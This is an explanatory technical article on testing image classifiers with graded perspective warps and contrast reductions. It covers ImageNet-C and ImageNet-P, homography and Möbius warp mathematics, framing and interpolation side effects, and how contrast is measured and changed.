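# Perspective and contrast transforms as robustness tests for image classifiers

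## What it means to test a classifier with graded transforms

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows, and a robustness test measures how well it still does this when someone alters the picture without changing its subject. The tester applies one kind of change, such as a tilt or a loss of contrast, to a set of labelled photographs and counts how many the classifier still names correctly. Repeating the count at several strengths of the change gives a curve that shows where the classifier begins to fail and how fast its accuracy falls.

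An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest score, however narrow the lead. In notation close to that of *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022), the answer is $f(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k s_k(x)$, where $s_k(x)$ is the score of category $k$ for the picture $x$. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this answer matches the label, and top-1 error is the share for which it does not. The usual test dataset is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its 2012 challenge version has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%. It contains 1.3 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, and published work such as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014)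 commonly uses the validation pictures for testing.

According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, yet about 12% of the validation labels are wrong. A classifier that correctly names a mislabelled picture is marked wrong. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) still judged the measure worth keeping, because the proportion of severe mistakes fell markedly as top-1 accuracy rose. Wrong labels are tolerable in graded tests because the same labels are used at every transform strength. They should mostly lower the top of the accuracy curve, and the drop should begin at roughly the same strength.

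Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on the untransformed test pictures, is weak evidence of how a classifier handles tilted or washed-out ones. Developers keep the test pictures out of training but, as Modas notes, typically assume that both sets come from the same distribution. If one test photograph in a hundred is badly washed out, a classifier that fails on every such photograph loses only one percentage point. High clean accuracy can hide a very large weakness. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested a large classifier that scored 99.8% on clean photographs sorted into 16 broad categories. Its accuracy fell to 24.6% when they pasted patches of other images over the photographs. Clean accuracy can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that the network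 DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean pictures (25.6% against 23.9%) but did better on their average over 15 kinds of degraded ones.

### Average accuracy over a set of transforms

A transform is a function that changes a picture but should leave its correct label unchanged. Much of the literature speaks of "corruptions", a word that suits noise and blur better than a change of viewpoint. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

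$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,( f(c(x)) = y )\,\big].$$

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out. Draw a picture $x$ with its label $y$ from the test distribution $D$, apply the transform $c$, and check whether the classifier's answer equals the label. The probability that it does is the accuracy under $c$. Then average that accuracy over transforms drawn from the set $C$. (The 2019 paper prints one bracket in the wrong place. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) has the formula as above, and computes it as a plain average over 19 corruptions at five severities each.)

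That average depends on the weights used. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the probability of drawing $c$ to approximate how often $c$ occurs in the world, but nobody has good figures for that. Their benchmark gives the five levels of each corruption equal weight, which treats the heaviest frost as being as common as the faintest.

A performance curve keeps apart what the average mixes together. Fix one type of transform and write $c_s$ for its version at strength $s$. The curve plots

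$$A(s) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,( f(c_s(x)) = y )$$

against $s$, and at the strength that leaves pictures untouched, $A(s)$ is the clean accuracy. Someone who knows how often each strength occurs where the classifier will work, say with probability $p(s)$, can compute the expected accuracy there as $\sum_s p(s)A(s)$. Nobody can go the other way and recover the curve from the average.

The phrase "should leave its correct label unchanged" applies only up to a point. A photograph becomes uniform grey if its contrast is reduced far enough, and shrinks to a line if it is tilted far enough. A classifier can't identify an object that is no longer visible, so both curves must end near chance. The interesting part of each curve is the range where a person could still name the object but the classifier cannot.

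Hendrycks and Dietterich also defined perturbation robustness, which can be measured without labels. It is the average over small changes $\varepsilon$ of $P(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))$, the share of pictures that receive the same answer before and after the change. A plainer name for that share is prediction consistency. Consistency can be high even when accuracy is low. For example, a classifier that answers "toucan" to every picture is perfectly consistent but right only about one time in a thousand.

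### Attacks and training

For many researchers "robustness" without an adjective has meant adversarial robustness, which is a different property. Hendrycks and Dietterich give its usual form as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,( f(x+\delta) = y ).$$

Here $\delta$ is an array of numbers the same size as the picture, which an attacker adds to it pixel by pixel. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of $\delta$ and must not exceed a small budget $b$. The minimum makes this a worst case. In practice, as in Modas's version of the problem, the attacker takes each picture separately and searches for the $\delta$ within the budget that most increases this classifier's loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). Corruption robustness is an average over changes that take no account of the classifier and need not be small in pixel terms. For example, a moderate tilt hardly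 troubles a human viewer, but it can change the value of nearly every pixel near an edge and so exceed any small budget.

The two properties are therefore separate by definition, and the evidence on whether improving one improves the other is mixed. Modas reports that standard augmentation does not improve adversarial robustness, and that training on attacked pictures may add little robustness to ordinary distortions. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a defence that attackers had already broken and found that it cut the rate of inconsistent answers under ordinary small changes by 41% in relative terms, on a benchmark of small pictures. It is safer to report both properties. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) does so, with one figure for clean pictures, one for ordinary corruptions and one for each of two standard attacks. But its corruption figure combines a joint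 brightness and contrast change with noise, blur, compression and cut-out patches, each at three levels, so it cannot show how accuracy declines with contrast alone.

Modas counts geometric changes among the possible attacks, so an attacker can also search for the worst tilt for each picture. A performance curve instead shows the average result when all pictures are given the same grade of tilt.

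In augmentation, the developer applies the same transforms to the training pictures, hoping that they will no longer affect the classifier's predictions. This may not work for transforms stronger than those used in training. In Modas's example, training with random rotations of up to 10° might not be enough for larger rotations at test time. The curve for an augmented classifier therefore partly reflects the range of strengths its developer chose.

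An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much this matters. They took the classifier that had scored 24.6% under pasted patches and trained it further on pictures with the same distortions as the test. Its accuracy rose to 67.4% under patches, and from 51.2% to 93.6% under a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines. Its clean accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Two classifiers with the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy can therefore have very different curves, and the reader needs to know which one was trained on the test distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to state whether they had trained on the benchmark's corruptions and discouraged them from doing so, though they allowed training with other distortions and the customary cropping and mirroring. They also supplied four extra corruption types for development, so that nobody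 would need to tune a classifier on the test itself.

Developers can apply that rule only if they know what their training pictures contain, and they often do not when the pictures number in the hundreds of millions and come from the web. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION, for the corruptions in the 2019 benchmark and easily found similar pictures. They concluded that good scores from web-trained classifiers may reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones. The same doubt must apply to perspective and contrast, since people often photograph signs from the side and landscapes in haze. A curve for such a classifier still shows users what accuracy to expect on tilted or faded pictures, but it is poor evidence of how the classifier will handle changes that its training pictures did not contain.

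### Why perspective and contrast make a useful pair

A digital picture assigns a value to each position, and a transform can act on the values or on the positions. The slides of the University of Waterloo's *Image Warping* lecture draw this line at the outset, and Whitaker, in *Geometric Transformations and Image Warping*, draws it too. Write $I(p)$ for the value of picture $I$ at position $p$, and $J$ for the new picture. A contrast change has the form

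$$J(p) = t(I(p)),$$

so that each pixel stays where it is and takes a new value. A perspective warp has the form

$$J(p) = I(w(p)),$$

so that each position in the new picture takes its value, unaltered, from some other position in the old one. For a flat surface seen at an angle, $w$ is a homography, a map that a 3 by 3 matrix describes.

An ideal perspective transform changes geometry but not contrast, and an ideal contrast transform does the opposite, so using both helps to locate a weakness. A classifier that holds up under low contrast but fails under tilt probably relies too much on how shapes and layouts look from the front. The reverse pattern suggests that it depends on the strength of edges. The two weaknesses also need different remedies. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that equalising the contrast of every picture before classification gave a modest overall gain. This step may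 undo much of a contrast change, but it does not correct the slant of edges.

Real warps are not ideal, which makes the distinction a little less clear. The position $w(p)$ usually falls between pixels. The University of Amsterdam's *Geometrical Operators* gives the example of needing the value at (6.4, 7.3) when the picture holds values only at whole numbers. The program must interpolate from the neighbouring pixels, which can soften fine detail. According to the Waterloo slides, homographies also enlarge some regions relative to others. A bright object on the enlarged side therefore takes up more of the new picture, which changes the overall mix of light and dark. Some of the accuracy lost under a tilt may be due to blur or altered brightness, so a careful tester keeps these side effects small.

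### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Most published results on graded transforms build on two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. Both start from the ImageNet validation images and keep their labels, including the incorrect ones.

For ImageNet-C they applied 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of each picture. The types fall into four groups:

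- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Where possible, ImageNet-C varies the corruption from picture to picture within a level, so no two pictures share a fog cloud. The pictures are stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the low-contrast ones are also slightly compressed. The 15 corruption types include contrast but not perspective. The closest type to perspective is elastic distortion, which stretches or squeezes small regions but does not imitate a new viewpoint.

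ImageNet-P tests a classifier's consistency. Each picture starts a sequence of more than 30 frames, and in most sequences every frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. One of the ten types of change is a tilt, which rotates the picture slightly in three dimensions to imitate a small shift of viewpoint. The score depends on how often the classifier's answer differs between neighbouring frames. In the noise sequences, the frames do not build on each other, so the answer for each frame is compared with the answer for the clean picture. The changes are kept small so that the frames stay close to ordinary photographs.

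ImageNet-P has a brightness sequence but none for contrast, so neither benchmark includes both tilt and contrast. The tilt score from one also can't be compared directly with the contrast score from the other, because they measure different things. The contrast score counts wrong answers on images that range from slightly to severely degraded, while the tilt score counts how often the classifier changes its answer between nearly identical frames, whether or not the answers are correct. Comparing the two transforms therefore requires a test designed to include both.

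### Three choices behind every curve

The designer of such a test must first choose a specific transform, because "perspective" and "contrast" each cover more than one. A perspective transform can tilt the image about a vertical or horizontal axis, and a contrast transform can lower or raise the contrast.

The tester must then choose which strengths to test and how far apart to space them. ImageNet-C numbers its levels from 1 to 5 for every type of corruption, but the same level isn't equivalent across types. AlexNet, an early network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as their baseline, averaged 56.5% error over the five brightness levels and 85.3% over the five contrast levels. Li and colleagues instead set their levels by results, tuning the harshest one until either people or a particular classifier did no better than chance. Even with a single transform, the range of strengths can affect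 which classifier scores higher. In an invented example, classifier A scores 78, 74, 66, 40 and 12% at five rising levels, and classifier B scores 72, 70, 64, 50 and 29%. B leads over all five levels, averaging 57% to A's 54%, but a tester who stopped at the third level would report that A leads by about 73% to 69%.

The last choice is which number to use as a summary of the whole curve. On transformed pictures, this choice can reverse the conclusion. Hendrycks and Dietterich summarised the same ImageNet-C results in two ways, both scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 by total error, much better than the older AlexNet, but 105.0 by the rise in error above each network's own clean error, slightly worse than AlexNet. The choice can be harmless on clean pictures, where *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported that three different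 measures of error ranked the competition entries in the same order.

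## How perspective warps are made and what sets their strength

A perspective warp redraws a flat picture as it would look from another position. Programs do this with a homography, which moves every point of the picture according to one 3 by 3 matrix. Any two photographs of the same flat surface, such as a poster or a road sign, differ by a homography if the camera behaves like a pinhole camera, with no lens distortion. The same holds for two photographs of any scene if the camera only turned on the spot between them. In a robustness test, the flat surface is the test photograph itself. The warped version looks roughly like a photograph of a tilted print, so it cannot show the hidden sides of objects as a real change of viewpoint would.

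### The matrix and its eight parameters

The calculation uses homogeneous coordinates, which add a third number to the usual two. The point $(x, y)$ becomes $(x, y, 1)$, and any multiple $(kx, ky, k)$ stands for the same point. A homography multiplies these three numbers by a matrix and then divides by the third result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ q \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} h_{11} & h_{12} & h_{13} \\ h_{21} & h_{22} & h_{23} \\ h_{31} & h_{32} & h_{33} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x' = \frac{u}{q}, \quad y' = \frac{v}{q}.$$

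Multiplying all nine entries of the matrix by the same nonzero number scales $u$, $v$ and $q$ equally and leaves the quotients unchanged, so only eight parameters are free. Programs usually fix the scale by setting $h_{33} = 1$. The six entries in the top two rows can shift, rotate, stretch and shear the picture, while $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ create the perspective. If $h_{31}$ and $h_{32}$ are both zero, $q$ equals 1 everywhere and the division has no effect. Otherwise $q$ varies across the picture, and regions where it is larger come out smaller, as distant objects do in a photograph.

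Few people choose the eight numbers directly. It is easier to say where the four corners of the picture should go, because each corner supplies two equations. If $(x, y)$ must land on $(x', y')$, then

$$h_{11}x + h_{12}y + h_{13} - h_{31}xx' - h_{32}yx' = x',$$
$$h_{21}x + h_{22}y + h_{23} - h_{31}xy' - h_{32}yy' = y'.$$

Four corners give eight linear equations in eight unknowns. These have exactly one solution as long as no three of the corners lie on a line, either before or after the warp. Software libraries offer a standard function that solves them. Intel's, for example, takes a rectangle and the four points its corners should move to, and returns the matrix.

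A homography keeps straight lines straight, because points that satisfy a linear equation in homogeneous coordinates still satisfy one after they are multiplied by a matrix. But it can make parallel lines converge, change right angles, and shift the midpoint of an edge so that it is no longer halfway along. A classifier that relies on the square corners of a window frame may therefore do much worse under such a warp, while one that relies on the straightness of a table edge is unaffected.

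### Turning the picture about its vertical axis

Plotting results against the strength of a perspective warp requires reducing its eight parameters to one. The usual way is to treat the image as a flat card and rotate it by an angle $\theta$ about the vertical line through its centre.

Put the origin at the centre of the card, and let the camera look straight at it from a distance $f$. Here $f$ is also the camera's focal length measured in pixels, so that the camera reproduces an untilted card at its original size. After the turn, a point that was at $(x, y)$ on the card has moved sideways to $x\cos\theta$, has kept its height $y$, and lies at a distance $f + x\sin\theta$ from the camera along the viewing direction. A pinhole camera multiplies position by focal length and divides by distance, which gives

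$$x' = \frac{f x\cos\theta}{f + x\sin\theta}, \qquad y' = \frac{f y}{f + x\sin\theta}.$$

In matrix form this is the homography

$$H_\theta = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ \sin\theta / f & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor $\cos\theta$ narrows the card as a whole, and the entry $\sin\theta/f$ makes its far side smaller than its near side.

For a picture 224 pixels wide and high, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, and a camera with a 50° field of view, $f = 112/\tan 25° \approx 240$ pixels, because half the picture must fill half the field of view. At $\theta = 20°$, the right-hand corners move from $(112, \pm 112)$ to about $(90.8, \pm 96.6)$, and the left-hand corners from $(-112, \pm 112)$ to about $(-125.2, \pm 133.3)$. The square becomes a trapezium with its short side on the right. Its vertical edges are still parallel, but the top and bottom edges now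 slope by 9.6° and would meet 660 pixels to the right of the centre. Two of the corner angles are now about 80° and the other two about 100°.

The right-hand corners have each moved 26.2 pixels and the left-hand ones 25.0, for a mean of 25.6 pixels, or 11.4% of the picture's width. This figure, the corner displacement, is a convenient measure of a warp's strength because a tester can compute it for any warp, however the program made it.

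The strength of the warp depends on the camera's field of view as well as the angle. A camera with a narrow field of view has to be far away for the card to fill its frame, so the distances to the card's near and far edges differ by only a small fraction. A wide-angle camera has to be close, so the same turn brings one edge very near to it, which strengthens the warp. The table repeats the calculation for three fields of view.

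| Field of view | Focal length (pixels) | Corner displacement at 20° | Corner displacement at 40° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 418 | 6.7% | 14.9% |
| 50° | 240 | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| 80° | 133 | 21.6% | 49.0% |

A 20° turn in front of the wide-angle camera moves the corners almost as far as a 40° turn in front of the camera with a 50° field of view. Two papers that both report accuracy "at 20°" may therefore have tested warps that differ in strength by a factor of three, so an angle is hard to interpret without the focal length or field of view.

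For small angles a simple formula covers all of these cases. Replacing $\sin\theta$ by $\theta$ (in radians) and $\cos\theta$ by 1 gives, for a square picture and a field of view $\varphi$,

$$\text{corner displacement} \approx 0.71\,\tan(\varphi/2)\,\theta.$$

For the 50° camera, this comes to about 0.58% of the width per degree. The approximation is close for this camera, giving 34.5% at 60° when the exact value is 35.0%. Equal steps in angle also produce nearly equal steps in displacement, whereas with the 80° camera displacement grows faster than the angle.

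### Random corners

Many programs don't use an angle and instead move the corners at random. One example is *RandomPerspective* in torchvision, the image package of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its source code shows that the setting `distortion_scale`, which ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5, sets the maximum distortion, though the documentation's phrase "degree of distortion" could easily be read as meaning a fixed strength. On each axis, every corner moves inward by a random whole number of pixels between zero and `distortion_scale` times half the image's width or height, with all values equally likely.

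At the default `distortion_scale`, each corner of a 224-pixel picture moves inward by 0 to 56 pixels along each axis. The mean distance is about 43 pixels, or 19% of the width, but any one corner may move as far as 79 pixels or not at all. In general, the mean distance is about 0.38 times `distortion_scale`, as a fraction of the width, so a setting of 0.3 matches the 20° tilt of the worked example on average. Because each setting covers many strengths, including some near zero, accuracy plotted against `distortion_scale` will usually fall more gently than it would if every picture had the same displacement.

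A second default matters even more in a test. The function warps each picture with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns it unchanged. If a classifier scores 80% on clean pictures and 50% on warped ones, a tester who keeps this default will report about 65%. The setting makes sense in training, where developers want a mix of clean and warped pictures, but for testing the probability should be 1.

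To make a graded test from random corners, the tester draws four corner movements, computes their mean length, and multiplies all four by the factor that brings that mean to the chosen value. PyTorch's *perspective* function then takes the four starting corners and four end corners and applies exactly that warp, with no random element. The function requires whole-number coordinates. Rounding is harmless when the corners move 25 pixels, but it can noticeably change a weak warp such as a 1° tilt with the 50° camera, which moves them by only 1.3 pixels.

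Random corners and tilts distort a picture differently, even when they displace the corners by the same amount. PyTorch moves the corners only inward, so the picture nearly always shrinks. On average it covers a share $(1 - s/2)^2$ of the frame, where $s$ is the `distortion_scale`, which is 56% at the default. If all four corners move inward by the same amount, the picture gets smaller without any change in perspective. For example, moving each corner 18 pixels along both axes shrinks the picture to 84% of its size, and the corner displacement is 25.6 pixels, the same as for the 20° tilt. Corner displacement is a good way to compare tilts made with different cameras, but it is less reliable for comparing a warp that tilts the picture with one that mostly shrinks it.

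Most random corner sets also correspond to no view of the card through a given camera, because a homography has eight free numbers, while the card's position and orientation have only six once the focal length is fixed. Above a `distortion_scale` of about two-thirds, one corner can move inward past the line that joins its two neighbours, giving a dented outline that no camera could record from a flat square in front of it.

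A function with the same name may also warp pictures differently in other software. *Differences with torchvision.transforms.RandomPerspective* compares PyTorch's function with its namesake in MindSpore, another machine-learning library. Both have a default scale and probability of 0.5. However, by default PyTorch calculates new pixel values with bilinear interpolation and MindSpore with bicubic, and only PyTorch lets the user choose the colour of the empty area around the warped picture.

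### The tilt sequences of ImageNet-P

The tilt perturbation in ImageNet-P, the 2019 consistency benchmark, rotates the image as a flat plane in 3D. Hendrycks and Dietterich call these rotations "minor". Because each frame builds on the previous one, strength can mean either the change from one frame to the next or the total tilt by the last frame. The benchmark's score depends on the change between frames.

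The total displacement over a sequence can be much larger than the displacement between consecutive frames. In a hypothetical example with the 50° camera, a step of 1° moves the corners by about 0.6% of the width, which a viewer would hardly notice. After 30 such steps in the same direction, the displacement is 17%. To place the sequences on an angle or displacement axis, a tester needs the angle per frame and the focal length from the program that generated them, because neither can be worked out from the description "minor".

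The way a program builds such a sequence also affects the pixels. Applying two homographies in succession is equivalent to applying a single one whose matrix is the product of the two. A program can therefore compute frame 30 from the clean photograph in one step, or it can warp frame 29 again. The geometry is identical, but the second method interpolates 30 times and blurs the picture a little more each time. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, a catalogue page for the benchmark's code, the sequences come as MP4 video, which adds further slight differences because its compression discards some detail.

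Besides tilt, ImageNet-P has separate sequences that slide, rotate and rescale the picture. The sliding sequences move it one pixel per frame. A tilt does a little of all three in different parts of the picture. If a classifier changes its answer as often when the picture only slides as when it tilts, its sensitivity to tilt may have little to do with perspective.

### The Möbius warp of ImageNet-PD

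ImageNet-PD is a benchmark made specifically for perspective, and its warp is not a homography. Chhipa, Chippa and colleagues (2024), in *Möbius Transform for Mitigating Perspective Distortions in Representation Learning*, wanted to imitate perspective without estimating the focal length or position of a camera. They treat each position as a single complex number $z = x + iy$ and apply a Möbius transform,

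$$z' = \frac{az + b}{cz + d}.$$

They set $a = d = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves $z' = z/(1 + cz)$ with the complex number $c$ as the only control. Its real part distorts the picture horizontally and its imaginary part vertically. The size of each part sets the strength, and the sign sets the direction. (Anyone rebuilding the warp should check the sign on a sample picture. The text assigns positive real values to the left view, while the captions assign negative ones.)

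The Möbius transform's formula resembles the tilt's, since both divide by 1 plus a term that grows to one side. The tilt's divisor is a real number, so it only changes a point's distance from the centre, whereas dividing by the Möbius transform's complex divisor also rotates the point about the centre. As a result, the Möbius transform preserves angles, as Chhipa and colleagues point out, and turns most straight lines into arcs of circles. A homography that includes perspective keeps straight lines straight but changes angles.

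The warp visibly bends the picture's edges. With $c = 0.2$ and coordinates that run from −1 to 1 across a 224-pixel picture, the middle of the left edge moves to 140 pixels from the centre line while its two ends move to 99, so the edge bulges outward by 41 pixels. The right edge bends inward by about 13 pixels. All four corners remain right angles. A small circle anywhere on the picture stays close to a circle, whereas tilting a card would turn it into an ellipse. The result looks like perspective because one side is larger than the other, but no pinhole camera could produce it from a flat picture. A classifier that fails on it may be failing because of the curved edges.

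The strength of the warp also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. The published algorithm applies the formula to pixel coordinates. With $c = 0.2$ and distances that reach 112 pixels or more, this would collapse nearly the whole picture onto a patch a few pixels across, so a working program must rescale the coordinates first. With coordinates from −1 to 1, the range of 0.2 to 0.3 that Chhipa and colleagues used for $c$ would displace the corners by roughly 20% to 31%, well more than the 20° tilt does.

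That range is narrow, so ImageNet-PD tests classifiers at roughly one strength. Its eight subsets cover four directions (left, right, top and bottom), each with two border treatments. A classifier's accuracy on them gives one point per direction, and a curve of accuracy against strength would need more values of $c$. The paper's sample images already use values from 0.1 to 0.5, so a graded version would be easy to make.

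### Borders, shrinking and lost content

A tilted square doesn't fit a square frame. In the 20° example, 12% of the output frame is empty, mostly along the right-hand side, and the enlarged left side extends past the frame, which cuts off 8% of the original picture. At 40°, the empty share doubles to 24%. Accuracy may fall because of the tilt, the empty border, or the loss of part of the object, and the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to separate these causes.

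The tester can trade one side effect for another by choosing how to frame the warped image. The options below all use the same 20° tilt.

| Framing | Empty share of the frame | Original picture lost | Corner displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the warp as it is | 12% | 8% | 11.4% |
| Shrink it until everything fits | 30% | none | 12.0% |
| Cut out the central filled square and enlarge it | none | 27% | 16.7% |

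Shrinking keeps every object in view but makes it smaller, and classifiers can be sensitive to size. Cropping removes the border but may cut off the object, and enlarging the picture afterwards increases the corner displacement by almost half. Testers should compute the displacement for the whole chain of operations, since the classifier receives only the final picture.

Each framing has a control that reproduces its side effect without the tilt. For the cropped version, the control is an upright crop that keeps the same area of the original. In the example, the tilted crop retains 73% of the photograph, so the tester takes a centred square of 191 pixels from the upright photograph, enlarges it to 224 pixels and measures accuracy on it. Suppose accuracy is 76% on whole pictures, 74% on the upright crop and 69% on the tilted one. The tilt itself then accounts for about five of the seven points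 lost. For the shrunken version, the control is an upright picture scaled down to the same area. For the version left with its empty border, the tester can paint the same border onto the upright photograph. That control is slightly too harsh, because the painted border covers 12% of the photograph while the tilt pushes only 8% out of view.

Testers can sometimes avoid the border by filling the gap from the surrounding photograph, since test pictures are usually crops from larger ones. The 20° tilt needs image content up to 144 pixels to the right of the centre and 135 pixels above and below it. A common ImageNet procedure scales the photograph's shorter side to 256 pixels before cutting out the central 224, which leaves 128 pixels on either side of the centre in that direction. The photograph can therefore fill the gap only up to a tilt slightly below 20°, and testing stronger tilts requires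 a tighter crop at every strength, including zero.

If the warp leaves a border, its colour depends on when the warp is applied. PyTorch fills the area outside the warped picture with 0 by default, which is black in an ordinary picture. But most programs also normalise each picture before classification, by subtracting the average colour of the training pictures and dividing by the standard deviation. If the warp comes after that step, 0 means an average grey. A black border also distorts measurements of brightness and contrast. If a picture has a mean intensity of 120 and a standard deviation of 60 on a scale from 0 to 255, replacing 12% of it with black lowers the mean to about 106 and raises the standard deviation to about 68, although nothing in the scene has gained contrast.

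ImageNet-PD includes each warp twice, once with a black border and once with the picture's edge pixels repeated outward, so it shows how much the fill can matter. Chhipa and colleagues found that AlexNet scored 4.1 percentage points higher with repeated pixels than with black. But the two vision transformers they tested, newer models that split the picture into patches and compare them with one another, scored 2.5 and 2.8 points lower with repeated pixels. Repeated pixels produce long streaks, which may lower some classifiers' accuracy more than plain black does. No fill is neutral for every classifier, so it is sensible to run the test with two fills and treat a large gap between the results as a warning.

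### Interpolation

The last side effect comes from the pixel grid. To avoid leaving holes, a program usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new picture it computes the matching position in the old one, which for the tilt is

$$x = \frac{f x'}{f\cos\theta - x'\sin\theta}, \qquad y = \frac{f y'\cos\theta}{f\cos\theta - x'\sin\theta}.$$

This position normally falls between pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which keeps the values sharp but makes slanted edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the closer ones more weight. It returns mid-grey halfway between a black pixel and a white one, so fine black and white stripes can lose all their contrast. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen pixels and keeps more detail.

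The algorithm that Chhipa and colleagues print works forwards instead, sending each old pixel to its new position, rounded to the nearest whole pixel. If implemented exactly as printed, it causes no blur but leaves gaps where the warp enlarges the picture. With $c = 0.2$ and coordinates from −1 to 1, neighbouring pixels in the middle of the left edge land about 1.6 pixels apart, so some pixels between them receive no value.

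Blur sets in abruptly once the picture is tilted. At 0° every position falls exactly on a pixel, so the picture is unchanged, while at 1° most positions fall between pixels and interpolation slightly softens almost the whole picture. An accuracy curve can therefore begin with a small drop caused by blur rather than geometry. To measure this effect, the tester can shift the untilted pictures by half a pixel horizontally and vertically, using the same interpolation method. With bilinear interpolation, each new pixel is then an equal average of four old ones, which is the strongest blur the method can cause at unchanged size. If accuracy hardly falls under this shift, blur is unlikely to explain much of the curve.

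At large angles, fine textures on the far side of the card break up into false patterns because the program has to squeeze many old pixels into a few new ones. At 60° with the 50° camera, each new pixel at the far edge covers about four old ones across, but bilinear interpolation uses only two of them. Smoothing the far side before sampling prevents these patterns. It also helps to start from the full-resolution photograph and to combine resizing, cropping and tilting into one matrix, so that the program interpolates only once. The untilted pictures should go through the same steps, with $\theta$ set to zero.

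## How contrast changes are made and what sets their strength

A contrast change leaves every pixel in place, so it avoids the empty borders and interpolation blur of a perspective warp. Its side effects come from the limits on pixel values, which in an ordinary 8-bit picture are whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Lowering the contrast squeezes these values into a narrower range with fewer whole numbers, and raising it pushes some of them past the ends of the scale. Nearly every program controls the change with one number, the contrast factor α, but programs differ in which grey they fade the picture towards.

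### Two measures of contrast

Michelson contrast compares the brightest value in a picture with the darkest:

$$C_M = \frac{I_{\max} - I_{\min}}{I_{\max} + I_{\min}}.$$

Michelson contrast suits a pattern of regular stripes, where the brightest and darkest values describe the whole pattern. In a photograph, it depends on as few as two pixels. A single black pixel in a shadow makes the contrast 1, the highest possible value, however faded the rest of the picture looks.

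RMS contrast uses every pixel. For $N$ pixels with values $x_i$ and mean $\mu$, it is the standard deviation

$$C_{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \mu)^2}.$$

RMS contrast, the standard deviation of the pixel values, can't exceed 127.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture that is half black and half white has this value. Some writers divide the standard deviation by the mean or use a scale from 0 to 1, so a value needs to be reported with its scale and any such division. The simplest way to measure a colour picture is to use its greyscale version.

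When a program computes either measure from stored pixel values, the result does not describe physical light. Under the usual encoding, a pixel value of 128 represents only about a fifth as much light as 255, so halving the differences between pixel values does not halve the differences in light.

### The standard operation

To change the contrast, a program picks a reference grey $m$ and multiplies each pixel's distance from it by α:

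$$x' = m + \alpha(x - m).$$

At α = 1 the picture stays as it was, and at α = 0 every pixel equals $m$. The new mean is $\mu' = m + \alpha(\mu - m)$. Subtracting it from the new pixel value gives

$$x'_i - \mu' = \alpha(x_i - \mu).$$

The reference grey $m$ cancels out, so every pixel's distance from the mean is multiplied by α, and so is the RMS contrast. This is exact as long as the program does not round or clip the values.

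Michelson contrast has no such simple rule. It becomes

$$C'_M = \frac{\alpha(I_{\max} - I_{\min})}{\alpha(I_{\max} + I_{\min}) + 2(1-\alpha)m},$$

which does depend on $m$. If $m$ is zero, α cancels and the Michelson contrast does not change at all.

### Which grey the picture fades towards

Although $m$ has no effect on RMS contrast, it changes the brightness, because the new mean is $\alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)m$. The table shows this for a dark picture with a mean of 60 and an RMS contrast of 30 at α = 0.2. In every row the RMS contrast falls to 6.

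| Reference grey $m$ | New mean | Result at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The picture's mean grey | 60 | Uniform grey, as bright as the picture was on average |
| The mean of each colour channel | 60 | Uniform patch of the picture's average colour |
| Mid-grey (127.5) | 114 | The same mid-grey for every picture |
| Zero | 12 | Black |

Two widely used Python libraries change a picture's contrast by blending it with a uniform grey, set to the mean of the picture's greyscale version. Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance* rounds that mean to a whole number. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.transforms.v2.functional._color* does nearly the same but leaves the mean unrounded. The two greys should differ by about one level at most, which is too little to matter.

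Old results may be less reliable because Pillow's predecessor, PIL, had an error in its contrast function. According to the mailing-list thread *ImageEnhance.Contrast*, the error was in code unchanged since 1996, and PIL's developer, Fredrik Lundh, corrected the calculation of the mean in 2009. In a related thread, *roop found an interesting flaw in PIL's ImageEnhance.py*, a contributor pointed out that the function could instead fade the picture towards its average colour.

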